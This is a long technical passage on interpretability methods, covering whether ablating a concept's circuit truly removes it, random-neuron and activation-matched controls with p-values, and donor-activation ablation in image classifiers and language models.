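### Dogs without the dog neurons

Ablation sometimes fails even to remove the behaviour. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight in the layers that connect the text prompt to the image. To find the neurons for a concept, they measured how strongly each weight affected the match between prompt and image, and kept those whose effect was more than two standard deviations above the average.

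This gave 14 neurons for "Dog", and the model still drew dogs with all 14 deactivated. It gave 23 for the style of Van Gogh, and deactivating those removed the style but also spoiled unrelated images. Mansi and colleagues conclude that information about dogs is spread across the whole network and that the 14 neurons hold only part of it.

The dogs would fit an OR gate with a branch outside the selected set, but the set may also have been too small. In a separate comparison, cutoffs of one, two and three standard deviations selected 34, 15 and 7 neurons, so a number like 14 depends on the choice of cutoff. The evidence for the dogs is also only a handful of sample pictures, without a success rate or a comparison with random neurons. Still, it shows that weights with a strong influence on a concept are not always the only ones that can produce it.

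### Traces of an ablated colour

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) is an example of the opposite case, in which ablation removes the behaviour almost perfectly but a trace of the concept may remain. Fraser and Wielopolski trained small networks to compress colours into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. During training, they pushed red towards the first number and everything else away from it. They could then delete red by permanently zeroing the weights into and out of that number.

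In the selected network, the reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to 0.343, about the one third expected from a network that answers with a random colour. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white didn't change.

Fraser and Wielopolski warn that ablation "may leave structural traces" that help someone recover what was removed. The trace they have in mind is an unusually short vector. As a made-up example, suppose the network compresses red to (2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) and lime to (0, 1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), both about 2 in length. Zeroing the first number leaves lime unchanged but shrinks red to a length of 0.1. The network then rescales every vector to length 1 before reconstructing the colour, so this difference in length doesn't appear in the output. Someone who looks at the vectors *before* the rescaling can still use it to pick out the reds.

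This remark is about a toy network and leaves open whether an attacker could use it in practice. But the principle applies widely: a hole in the activations that appears only when the concept is present is itself a sign of the concept.

### Probing classifiers that have forgotten a class

The obvious experiment on image classifiers, ablating a concept's circuit and then probing what remains, seems to be rare. The closest evidence comes from machine unlearning, where researchers try to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Their methods usually adjust weights, often by further training, so the results apply to circuit ablation only by analogy, but they show how far a model's output and activations can diverge.

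*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After using each method to remove one class, the researchers froze the network and trained a linear probe on all ten classes with their original labels. Four of the methods had reduced the network's own accuracy on the removed class to 0.02% or less, but the probes still classified 70% to 83% of its images correctly.

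The probe got 98.2% on the original network. The researchers also trained a network from scratch without the forgotten class, and on this one the probe got 45.1%. That is the right baseline, rather than chance (10%), because a network that has never seen a horse still learns about legs, fur and grass from deer and dogs, and a probe can combine those features to recognize horses. The original network therefore had an advantage of about 53 points, and the four methods left between 47% and 72% of that advantage in place.

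The comparison also addresses a common objection to probes, that a probe may learn the concept from its own training examples instead of detecting it in the network. The probe clearly does some of this here, because it reached 45.1% on a network that had never been trained on the class. Only a score above that is evidence that something has survived.

One of the four methods, SSD, is fairly close to ablation. *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes SSD as dampening the weights that are critical to the data the model should forget, without retraining. After SSD, output accuracy on the forgotten class was zero and probe accuracy was 70%.

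*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that so much information remains in the activations because the unlearning methods it examined mainly changed the weights of the final classifier. Those weights no longer lined up with the forgotten class, but the layers below still represented it as before. As in the first toy network, the information is present but no longer affects the output. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for models that match images with text. Probes still classified the forgotten classes with high accuracy because the method had broken the association between images and text but left the image features largely unchanged.

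In addition to probing, *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images in their activations. If an edited network still resembles the original more than it resembles the retrained one, the editing hasn't changed its representation the way retraining would.

### An ablation compared with retraining

Chang and colleagues come closer than any of these to a test of circuit ablation on classifiers. They traced the output score for a class back through the network to find the neurons that contributed most to it. In a single late layer, they then set all the weights leading into those neurons to zero. They compared the result with a network retrained from scratch without the class:

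| Dataset | Forgotten class: ablated | Forgotten class: retrained | Other classes: ablated | Other classes: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 0% | 97% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% | 0% | 97% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0% | 82% | 82% |
| mini-ImageNet | 0% | 0% | 83% | 83% |

On CIFAR-10, the ablation took 14 seconds and retraining took eight minutes. Chang and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack, which uses the network's output probabilities to infer whether particular images were in its training data. The attack failed almost completely on the forgotten class after ablation, as it did after retraining.

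The ablation removes the behaviour very well, but these measurements all use the output, and the ablated and retrained networks must be quite different internally. The ablation changed one late layer, so the activations before that layer are identical to those of the original network. A probe on those activations would do exactly as well as it did before the ablation, whereas the retrained network never learned the class in any layer.

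Chang and colleagues reject editing only the output layer because they think it would suppress the answer without truly unlearning the class. The same objection applies, slightly less strongly, to editing the layer just before it. It also applies to any circuit that starts partway through a network.

### Testing whether the concept comes back

A probe shows that information is present, but not how easily the network could start using it again. Relearning tests measure this more directly, and they vary a lot in how much help they give the network.

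*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) describes an especially minimal test of whether a classifier has forgotten a class. The experimenter retrains only the final layer, on images of the *other* classes, and then checks whether the classifier recognises the forgotten class again. Since the retraining includes no examples of that class, any recovery would suggest that unlearning had not fully removed it. The paper also uses a test that requires no training. The experimenter averages the activations for a few images of the forgotten class and checks whether the activations for new images of that class lie closer to this average than to the averages for other classes.

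*Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) examines what someone could recover using only the released model and artificial images. It reports the results alongside those of a linear probe because the two measure different things. A probe trained on real labelled photographs shows what the activations make available to someone who already has examples of the class, which an outsider may not have.

Relearning tests can also support the claim that a concept was removed. Mansi and colleagues went on to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning, updating their list of relevant neurons at every step. They then tried to restore it by training the edited model on 349 nude images for 30 steps. The share of its pictures that a detector flagged rose only from 0.27% to 0.38%. A longer attack might restore more, and they didn't repeat the test on the model whose neurons were switched off without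 fine-tuning, which is the relevant test for ablation.

Like probing, relearning needs a comparison, because any capable classifier can learn about tabbies from enough photographs, even one that has never seen a cat. It would count against durable removal if the ablated network relearned tabbies faster than a network trained without them could learn them. In the toy example, relearning in three steps was suspicious because a network without B would have had nothing ready to use.

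### When behaviour is all that matters

Behavioural removal is still often exactly what people want. The CLIP model that read the word "green" on a red traffic light was relying on a spurious cue, a feature that influences the answer when it shouldn't. Its users need it to stop labelling lights by their captions. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether a probe could still decode the text, and the model's ability to read might be useful for other tasks. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that ablation can match retraining on this sort of criterion in a tiny fraction of the time.

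Fraser and Wielopolski likewise argue that the choice between temporarily suppressing a concept and permanently deleting it depends on the application. The stronger senses of removal matter when someone else will get the weights, when other people will build on the network's features, or when a company has promised that nothing learned from certain data remains.

Behavioural removal has to hold for the inputs the model will receive in use, and a backup path may be inactive on the test images but respond to others. Mansi and colleagues tested an image generator edited with SalUn, an earlier method that removes a concept by fine-tuning selected weights. The edited model produced nudity for 2% of the prompts in one standard collection, and for 32% when an attacker optimised the prompts against that model.

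## Whether random neurons are a strong enough comparison

Both the case for removal and the case against it depend on the assumption that recognition failed because of *which* neurons the experimenter ablated. The random-neuron control tests this assumption against the null hypothesis that ablating any set of neurons of the same size would do as much damage as ablating the circuit.

### The test and its p-value

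A full version of the test has four steps.

1. Find the circuit, and keep a separate collection of test images that played no part in finding it.
2. Ablate the circuit and record the damage, such as the fall in accuracy on the tabby photographs in the test collection.
3. Draw a random set with the same number of neurons in each layer, ablate it in the same way, and record the damage on the same photographs.
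4. Repeat step 3 many times and count the random sets that did at least as much damage as the circuit.

The result is a p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of random sets at least as damaging) / (1 + number of random sets drawn)

If the null hypothesis is true, the circuit is effectively another random set, equally likely to hold any rank when the sets are ordered by damage. With 999 random sets and the circuit, it has a 5% chance of being among the 50 most damaging of the 1,000. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the circuit is one of the ranked sets. Without this, a circuit that did more damage than every random set would get *p* = 0, even though a limited number of draws can't rule out an equally damaging set.

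The number of random sets limits how small the p-value can be. With twenty sets, it can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, which is barely under the usual cutoff of 0.05. If one random set matches the circuit, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. A researcher who tests circuits for ten concepts might divide the cutoff by ten, because ten tests give ten chances of a lucky result. Each circuit then needs a p-value of 0.005 or less, which takes at least 199 random sets.

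Drawing more random sets doesn't make up for having too few photographs. The test compares sets on one fixed collection of images, and a ranking based on 30 photographs might change with another 30. A small p-value also doesn't measure the amount of damage. In a network that random ablation barely affects, ablating a circuit that lowers accuracy by three points could do more damage than ablating any of the 999 random sets, so a researcher should report the damage alongside the p-value.

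### Which neurons are comparable

The result depends heavily on how the experimenter draws the random sets. Suppose ablating a tabby circuit of 40 neurons cuts accuracy from 90% to 20%, and the experimenter draws 999 random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the circuit. Ablating most of these sets lowers accuracy by a few points, but ablating one of them lowers it as much as ablating the circuit does, so *p* = 2/1,000 = 0.002.

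The experimenter then draws another 999 sets, this time matching each circuit neuron with a random neuron from the same layer that has about the same average activation on tabby photographs. Of these sets, 60 do as much damage as the circuit, so *p* = 61/1,000 = 0.061, which is above the usual cutoff.

Ablating the circuit did the same damage in both tests, and only the null hypothesis changed. Random sets of neurons rarely do this much damage (p = 0.002), but equally active sets do it about 6% of the time (p = 0.061), so much of the circuit's apparent importance may come from its neurons simply being active. This doesn't mean the circuit's neurons are interchangeable with other active ones, since 94% of the active sets did less damage. The second p-value also isn't clearly above 0.05, because with 999 draws the true share of equally damaging sets could easily be anywhere from 4.5% to 7.5%.

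Matching the random neurons to the circuit by layer matters because layers differ in width and in how much each neuron contributes. If a circuit has ten neurons in a layer of 100 and ten in a layer of 1,000, a random draw of 20 neurons from the two layers together will take about 18 from the wide layer. If neurons in the narrow layer matter more, such sets will be too weak a comparison.

Activation strength is also an imperfect basis for comparison. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant doesn't change what the network computes. With a constant of 10, the neuron's activation is ten times as large, but its effect on the next layer is the same. For one of their measurements, they therefore multiply each neuron's average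 activation by the overall size of its outgoing weights, because this rescaling doesn't change the product. Random sets that match a circuit on this product would be a fairer comparison than sets that match it on activation.

Matching can also be too strict. If each random neuron had to have the same individual effect on the tabby logit as the circuit neuron it is matched to, then in a network that simply adds up its neurons' contributions, every random set would do as much damage as the circuit, and no circuit could pass the test. Sometimes no match exists. If a circuit consists of the 40 most active neurons in a layer, no equally active neurons are left to draw.

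The experimenter also has to decide whether random sets may include circuit neurons. If the circuit makes up a tenth of each layer, a random set will contain about a tenth of the circuit, and ablating it will do some damage for that reason. Drawing only from neurons outside the circuit avoids this overlap, but makes it easier for ablating the circuit to do more damage than ablating a random set.

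### Four convolutional networks

Kwon and colleagues tried both kinds of draw on image classifiers. The earlier figures for ResNet50 and ResNet101 come from this experiment, in which they also tested two other networks and zeroed equally many neurons from the complement. Subtracting the average logits after each ablation from the intact ones, over 100 ImageNet photographs, gives these drops:

| Network | Intact logit | Drop, circuits | Drop, random neurons | Drop, complement neurons |
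|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 10.76 | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 11.28 | 3.66 | 2.88 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 8.01 | 1.91 | 1.01 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 4.39 | 2.33 | 1.46 |

Across the four networks, Kwon and colleagues report a mean drop of 8.60 for circuits and 2.35 for random neurons, but the ratio between the two varied widely. It was highest in ResNet50, at about seven to one, and lowest in MobileNetV3, a compact network, at less than two to one. MobileNetV3's ratio is low mainly because ablating its circuits had so little effect, so perhaps the method captured less of what the network uses. Having fewer neurons doesn't seem to have made it especially sensitive to random ablation, since its random drop is smaller than ResNet101's.

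Kwon and colleagues report a mean drop of 1.74 for the complement, but this seems to be wrong, because the four networks' figures average 1.60. The version published at ICCV, a computer vision conference, has the same mismatch. Another table, for ResNet50 alone, gives 1.74 as the average drop for random neurons, so they may have put that number in the wrong place. The correction slightly helps their case, because neurons outside the circuit are supposed to matter little. Ablating the complement also caused a smaller drop than ablating random neurons in all four networks, as one would expect if the random sets included some circuit neurons.

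The circuits have several advantages over the random neurons. Kwon and colleagues start each circuit with a neuron whose activation on the photograph is among its top 1% over the whole dataset. They zero that neuron, find the neurons in the next layer whose activations fall most, and add those that also tend to respond to the same images. They then repeat the procedure from the added neurons. The circuits therefore contain neurons that are active on this photograph and affect the next layer when zeroed, and the test zeroes them on the same photograph.

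Kwon and colleagues used as many random neurons as there were in the circuits, but they don't mention matching them by layer or activation. So the results show that their selection procedure is much better than random selection, but not how it compares with choosing equally active neurons. They also report only one average per network for the random neurons, without the spread over different random sets, so a reader can't calculate a p-value.

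### Logits and predictions

A fall in the logit doesn't show that the prediction changed, since the other logits may have moved too. Suppose a photograph gives "tabby" a logit of 17 and "Egyptian cat" 11. If an ablation lowers them to 6 and 2, the tabby logit falls by 11, but the answer is still "tabby" as long as the other classes stay below 6. If another ablation lowers "tabby" only to 15 but raises "Egyptian cat" to 16, the answer is wrong after a drop of just 2. Lowering all 1,000 ImageNet logits by 11 would leave every predicted probability unchanged.

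Accuracy avoids this problem, and so does the difference between the correct logit and the highest incorrect one. Kwon and colleagues used accuracy for three transformer-based classifiers because these models contain layer normalization, which rescales activations and can hide a difference in the logits even when the final decision changes.

| Model | Intact accuracy | Circuits ablated | Random neurons ablated |
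|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.61% | 58.47% | 77.19% |
| Swin-T | 81.92% | 36.92% | 81.34% |
| CLIP-ViT | 62.19% | 23.78% | 59.75% |

Ablating the circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 points on average. Ablating random neurons lowered it by only 0.81 points on average, and made ViT slightly more accurate, so ablating almost any set of neurons that contributes to the predictions would have caused a larger drop than ablating random ones.

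### Why random neurons are easy to beat

Many neurons are inactive on any given image, so zeroing them changes nothing. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a photograph activates 100 of them. A random set of 40 will contain about four active neurons, whereas a circuit of 40 may consist entirely of active ones. Ablating the circuit would then change about ten times as many activations as ablating the random set, even though the two sets are the same size.

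A side experiment by Kwon and colleagues gives similar evidence. When they loosened the threshold for admitting neurons to a circuit, ablating the circuit lowered the logit by about the same amount. They suggest that only a small part of the network responds to a given image and that the rest is redundant.

The replacement value also affects this comparison. If the experimenter sets neurons to their dataset mean instead of zero, ablating an inactive neuron turns it on. Ablating random neurons then disrupts the network more, but any harm comes from adding a false signal rather than removing a real one. The difference in effect between ablating the circuit and ablating random neurons may therefore depend on whether the experimenter uses zero or mean ablation, even if the circuit is equally important in both cases.

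Trained networks also tolerate losing many neurons that they do use. Sager and colleagues measured this tolerance in networks far smaller than an image classifier, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 31. Researchers use this task to study grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it can solve new ones.

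After training, Sager and colleagues deleted neurons from the first hidden layer by setting their outgoing weights to zero. They did this in three ways: at random, from the largest outgoing weights downwards ("norm-ranked" deletion), and greedily, at each step deleting the neuron whose loss lowered test accuracy most. For random and norm-ranked deletion they calculated a *deletion tolerance*, the average test accuracy as the deleted share of the layer rises from 0 to 80%. They compared ordinary training with a modified version that gives every neuron an equally strong learning signal:

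| Measurement | Ordinary training | Equalized training |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly unused neurons, out of 256 | about 84 | 0 |
| Tolerance of random deletion | 0.674 | 0.770 |
| Tolerance of norm-ranked deletion | 0.332 | 0.581 |
| Greedy deletions before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |

The ordinary network's accuracy averaged 67% over random deletions of up to four fifths of the layer. Assuming that accuracy never rises as more neurons are deleted, it must have been at least 65% after random deletion of a tenth of the layer, or about 26 neurons. Greedy deletion of only 23 neurons brought it below 50%.

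Part of the reason is that about a third of the ordinary network's neurons are nearly unused, meaning their outgoing weights are less than a tenth of the layer's average. A random set of 23 would include seven or eight of them. But the remaining neurons are partly redundant too. When the researchers deleted neurons in the order that did the least harm, the ordinary network stayed above 90% accuracy until about 191 of the 256 were gone. They also trained a network with AdamW, a variant of the ordinary training procedure. Its outgoing weights were nearly equal, but 77 of its neurons were still enough for 95% accuracy.

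In a random-neuron control, the difference between ablating a circuit and ablating random neurons can depend on how the network was trained, even when the computation is the same. The ordinary and equalized networks learned the same algorithm and reached 99.8% and 97.6% test accuracy, but the gap between random and norm-ranked deletion was 0.34 in the ordinary network and 0.19 in the equalized one.

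Width matters as well. Sager and colleagues estimate the effective number of neurons from the size *a* of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective number = (sum of all *a*)² / (sum of all *a*²)

If 100 neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have weights of zero, the formula gives 100 effective neurons. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective neurons in a layer of 256 but only 332 in a layer of 2,048. In the wider network, a random set would consist mostly of neurons with little influence on the output.

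A particular image classifier may not have a third of its neurons idle, because the share can depend on how a network is trained. In a 30-million-parameter language model, Sager and colleagues found 24% of the neurons they examined nearly unused after one common form of training and 0.9% after training with AdamW. It's easy enough to count a network's idle neurons before deciding whether random neurons are a fair comparison.

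### Harder comparisons

In CatFish, Rajaram and colleagues ablated strongly activated neurons. A researcher can also ablate the components that the discovery method ranked just below the circuit.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* does this for connections in language models. The models had to continue sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, or "The bridge was flooded by the", which calls for an inanimate cause. The researchers ranked each model's connections by their estimated effect on this choice. They compared ablating the top 20 with ablating successive bands of 20, from ranks 21–40 down to ranks 181–200, and with ablating 100 random sets of 20 from the same range. The table gives the share of the behaviour that remained:

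| Model | Top 20 ablated | Most damaging band | Most damaging of 100 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.014 | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.741 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.696 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.583 | 0.749 |

None of the 100 random sets did as much damage as the top 20 in any model, so the formula gives *p* = 1/101, or about 0.01, for each. This null hypothesis is much harder to reject than the usual one because every random set came from the 200 highest-ranked connections. Even the most damaging random set left 58% of the behaviour intact, while ablating the top 20 left at most 6%. The researchers ranked the connections on 500 pairs of sentences and measured the damage on at least 3,800 others, so the top 20 had no advantage from being tested on the examples used to select them.

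In every model, the most damaging band did more harm than the most damaging random set. A band can contain 20 of the more important connections, while a random set mixes them with less important ones. Deliberately chosen comparison sets may therefore provide a stronger test than a hundred random ones. There are roughly 10²⁶ ways to choose 20 connections from 180, so the worst of 100 random draws is weak evidence of how damaging the worst possible set would be.

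The paper describes the sampled sets as "disjoint", which must mean that they don't overlap with the top 20, since 180 connections can supply only nine sets of 20 that don't overlap with each other. The p-value calculation allows the sampled sets to overlap with each other. Sets with the same number of ranked connections may also contain different numbers of smaller connections, because each ranked connection can bundle several. The top 20 contained between 22 and 36 of these smaller connections, depending on the model. This probably doesn't matter when the differences in damage are so large.

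This result comes from language models, so it doesn't show how an image classifier would behave. A similar test on CatFish would prune the neurons that Cross-Layer Attribution ranked just outside the tabby circuit.

Circuits can also be compared with those found by another discovery method. Kwon and colleagues compared their circuits with those of Rajaram and colleagues in the last block of ResNet50, removing or inserting connections in order of rank, starting with the highest. The curves for Rajaram and colleagues' method were slightly steeper, although Kwon and colleagues report a larger drop for their own method when removing connections. If two methods choose different components and both easily beat random ones, the random comparison can't show which method found the better circuit.

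Greedy deletion is an even stronger comparison, but it takes a lot of computation. The 23 deletions in Sager and colleagues' ordinary network required more than 5,000 evaluations of the test set, because each step tries every remaining neuron. It can also miss neurons that do damage only when ablated together, such as the two inputs of an OR gate. And a greedy set may do more damage than a correct tabby circuit without having anything to do with tabbies, because the neurons whose loss hurts accuracy most may be needed for every class. Comparing with a circuit found for another class helps show whether the damage is specific to the concept.

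For most purposes, activation-matched sets and next-ranked components seem the most useful comparisons. They are active enough that ablating them can do substantial damage. If ablating the circuit doesn't impair the concept more than ablating them does, there is little reason to think the circuit is special.

### Formal tests of a circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed a set of statistical tests for circuits in language models, two of which compare the proposed circuit with random ones. One checks whether ablating the proposed circuit does more damage than ablating random circuits, which is essentially the random-set test described above. The other checks whether the proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do.

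In three stricter tests, Shi and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it. An ideal circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model on a given input as to underperform it. The complement's output should be statistically independent of the full model's. Each connection in the circuit should matter more than a random connection added to the circuit. Shi and colleagues applied their tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits hard-coded into a model met the ideal standards, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

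Having too few examples makes it harder for a circuit to pass a comparison with random circuits, because passing requires rejecting the null hypothesis. It makes the stricter tests easier to pass, because a circuit passes those when the researcher fails to reject the hypothesis that it is ideal. A statement that a circuit passed one of the stricter tests therefore means little without the number of examples.

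### Sample size and choosing among candidates

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, studied how much data a claim about a circuit needs. Their main experiments, on language models, tested whether a circuit was enough to produce a behavior, rather than whether damaging it removed the behavior. They copied the activations of a few attention heads, the components that move information between words, from a donor prompt with a different answer. A set of heads counted as a circuit if the model then ranked the donor's answer above the original in, for example, more than 90% of cases. Any test that compares a measured score with a threshold has the same statistical problems.

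For six GPT-2-type models, they calculated the exact success rate of every possible set of 14 candidate heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. This let them set a threshold half a percentage point above the best small set's success rate, so the claim that some small set clears the threshold was false. To imitate usual practice, they then estimated every set's success rate on a limited sample and accepted the claim if any estimate cleared the threshold. This procedure accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

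An estimate of a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 100 prompts and 0.7 with 2,000, so either estimate can easily be off by half a point. There are also many candidates, and only one has to score well by chance. Fourteen heads give 105 sets of one or two heads and 469 sets of up to three.

He and colleagues show that the number of interventions needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so halving the distance quadruples the number. The same rule roughly applies to an ablation test. If ablating a tabby circuit lowers accuracy by 70 points and ablating its strongest rival lowers it by 30, a modest number of photographs is enough to tell them apart. If ablating the tabby circuit lowers accuracy by only 32 points, the difference is one twentieth as large and the experimenter needs about 400 times as many photographs.

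A test can account for a search through many candidate circuits without needing many more interventions. With He and colleagues' method, the number of extra interventions grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. When a search proposes candidates one after another, the method counts only evidence collected after each proposal, so the data that suggested a circuit are never used to confirm it. In larger language models, they registered 223 claims before testing, along with the number of interventions they expected each to need. The method certified 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each.

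Ablation studies of image classifiers involve similar choices, such as the layer, the size of the circuit and the replacement value. If a researcher tries ten settings and reports the best, the chance that at least one gives *p* ≤ 0.05 by luck is about 40% if the tests are independent. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the setting on one collection of images and test it on another. Alternatively, the researcher can try all ten settings for each random draw as well, and compare the best result from each draw with the circuit's best.

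He and colleagues also distinguish the claim that some set of at most *k* heads is enough, which needs only one example, from the claim that no smaller set is enough, which requires evidence against every smaller set. In the larger models, testing every head individually took about 1,000 interventions, and testing every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000.

The claim that no other set of the same size does as much damage as the circuit is also about every set, so drawing random sets can't establish it. Suppose ablating a circuit of 20 components does more damage than ablating any of 999 random sets drawn from a pool of 180 components. The p-value is 0.001, but if one in a thousand of the possible sets were as damaging as the circuit, there would be about 10²³ of them.

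## What replacing activations with those of an unrelated class tests

Comparing a circuit with random neurons can't show whether the classifier fails because it has lost the concept or because zeros in those particular neurons disrupt the later layers. To address this, the corrupted-input control replaces the circuit's activations with those from an input of an unrelated class instead of zeros.

### What "corrupted" refers to

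Researchers use the word "corrupted" for several things. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) use it for inputs that resemble the originals but differ in a way that drastically changes the output, such as a sentence with different names. They also describe a method that adds random noise to the numbers representing a sentence, and the resulting activations are called corrupted too. No input produces a zeroed activation, so it is clearest to call it "zeroed" and keep "corrupted" for inputs.

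Which input counts as corrupted also depends on the behaviour under study. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit that lets a word pasted onto a photograph mislead CLIP. They therefore used the photograph with the word as the "clean" input and the untouched photograph as the "corrupted" one.

Miller and colleagues list four tests that a pair of inputs makes possible. With a tabby as the clean image and a tench as the corrupted one, they are:

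| The network processes | The experimenter copies the other image's activations into | If the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| The tabby | The circuit | The network stops recognising the tabby |
| The tabby | The complement | The network still recognises the tabby |
| The tench | The circuit | The network recognises a tabby |
| The tench | The complement | The network still doesn't recognise a tabby |

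Claims about removing a concept depend on the test in the top row. Much of the published work with donors uses one of the other tests, so its results are only indirect evidence about those claims.

### Donor ablation step by step

To ablate a tabby circuit with a tench donor, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run the network on the tench photograph and store the activation of every neuron in the circuit.
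2. Run the network on the tabby photograph.
3. When the computation reaches a circuit neuron, overwrite its activation with the value stored for the same neuron. In a convolutional network this copies a whole map of values, so any tench pattern arrives at the position it had in the donor photograph.
4. Let the remaining layers compute, and record the logits of all the classes.

The advantage over zeroing is that the network produces each replacement value on real images. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 5 to 9 across all natural photographs. The later layers have never received a zero from it, so their response to one may be arbitrary. An image from an unrelated class might supply a 6, which is within the range those layers normally receive.

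The combination of values can still be new to the network. Li and Janson argue that nearly any change to an internal component produces a new combination, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Like Grant and colleagues, they don't think every new combination is harmful.

The disadvantage is that donor activations add content of their own, which can change the network's prediction even when zeroing the circuit would not. Suppose the tabby circuit contributes 4 to the tabby logit and 0 to the tench logit, and the rest of the network contributes 2 to tabby and 1 to tench. The intact network scores 6 for tabby and 1 for tench. Zeroing the circuit reduces the tabby score to 2 and leaves the tench score at 1, so the prediction is still "tabby". Suppose the circuit's activations are instead replaced with those from a tench photograph, on which the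 circuit contributes 0 to tabby and 3 to tench. The scores are then 2 for tabby and 4 for tench, and the prediction changes to "tench".

The complement's tabby evidence was 2 in both cases, enough for a correct answer after zeroing. The donor changed the answer by adding evidence for tench. A researcher who recorded only the wrong label might conclude that the network could no longer recognise the tabby.

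Li and Janson illustrate the same difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and tells them apart using only one component. If the component's information were removed, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead carries the value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. They call this spoofing, and it happens even though the component takes that value on a real input.

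### Why donors and zeros can disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives the general rule for an idealised network in which the components' contributions to a score simply add up. Let the score be the tabby logit minus the tench logit, and write *c*(image) for the circuit's contribution to it. Then:

change from copying in a donor = *c*(donor) − *c*(original)

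change from deleting the circuit = −*c*(original)

In the example, *c* is 4 for the tabby photograph and −3 for the tench. Replacing the tabby activations with the tench activations therefore lowers the score by 7, from 5 to −2, whereas zeroing them lowers it by 4, from 5 to 1. The additional drop of 3 comes from the inserted tench evidence.

Copying in a donor's activations doesn't always change the score more than deleting the circuit does. If *c* were also 4 for a photograph of an Egyptian cat, copying in the activations from that photograph would leave the score unchanged, while deleting the circuit would still lower it by 4.

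Khemais also constructs cases in which copying in any single component flips the decision but deleting any single component doesn't. Suppose two neurons each contribute 2 to the score when the input is a tabby and −3 when it is a tench, and nothing else contributes. The intact score for a tabby is 4. Copying one neuron's value from the tench gives 2 − 3 = −1, and the negative score changes the answer to "tench". Zeroing one neuron leaves a score of 2, so the answer is still "tabby". The two tests give different results even though this network has no hidden backup that becomes active after the ablation.

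These results assume that changing one component doesn't change what the others contribute, which is often false. Khemais trained small transformers on an artificial task and found that the idealised model predicted their behaviour less accurately when the components interacted more (rank correlation −0.83 across 39 ablations). In an image classifier, inserting tench evidence into an early layer could also change the neurons outside the circuit, so the complement's contribution wouldn't stay at 2 and 1.

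### Separating lost evidence from inserted evidence

An obvious precaution is to use donors from many classes, so that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of tench photographs. On its own this isn't enough. Extend the example with a third class, banana, for which the rest of the network contributes nothing, and suppose that on a banana photograph the circuit contributes 3 to banana and nothing to the other classes:

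| Circuit's activations | Tabby | Tench | Banana | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 1 | 0 | Tabby |
| Zeroed | 2 | 1 | 0 | Tabby |
| From a tench | 2 | 4 | 0 | Tench |
| From a banana | 2 | 1 | 3 | Banana |
| From another tabby | 6 | 1 | 0 | Tabby |

Both unrelated donors change the answer, and so would a donor from any other class to which the circuit added 3. Tabby recognition could fail with all of a hundred donor classes even if the complement still favoured tabby over every class that the donor's activations hadn't boosted.

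Recording the donor class's logit helps explain the network's wrong answer, which changes with the donor. The experimenter can then leave out the donor's class and check whether tabby still beats the remaining classes. In the table it does, by 2 to 0 with the tench donor and 2 to 1 with the banana donor. The tabby logit falls from 6 to 2 in all three ablations, so the circuit supplied two thirds of it regardless of the replacement value. In a real network, inserted evidence could also affect the tabby logit, since later layers may use signs of a tench to suppress "tabby".

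Averaging the donors' activations before inserting them would weaken the evidence for each donor class. If each of ten donor classes gets 3 from its own photographs and contributions add up, the average contributes only 0.3 to each class, and tabby outscores tench 2 to 1.3. But there may be no photograph that produces the average activations, so averaging loses some of the advantage that donors had over zeros.

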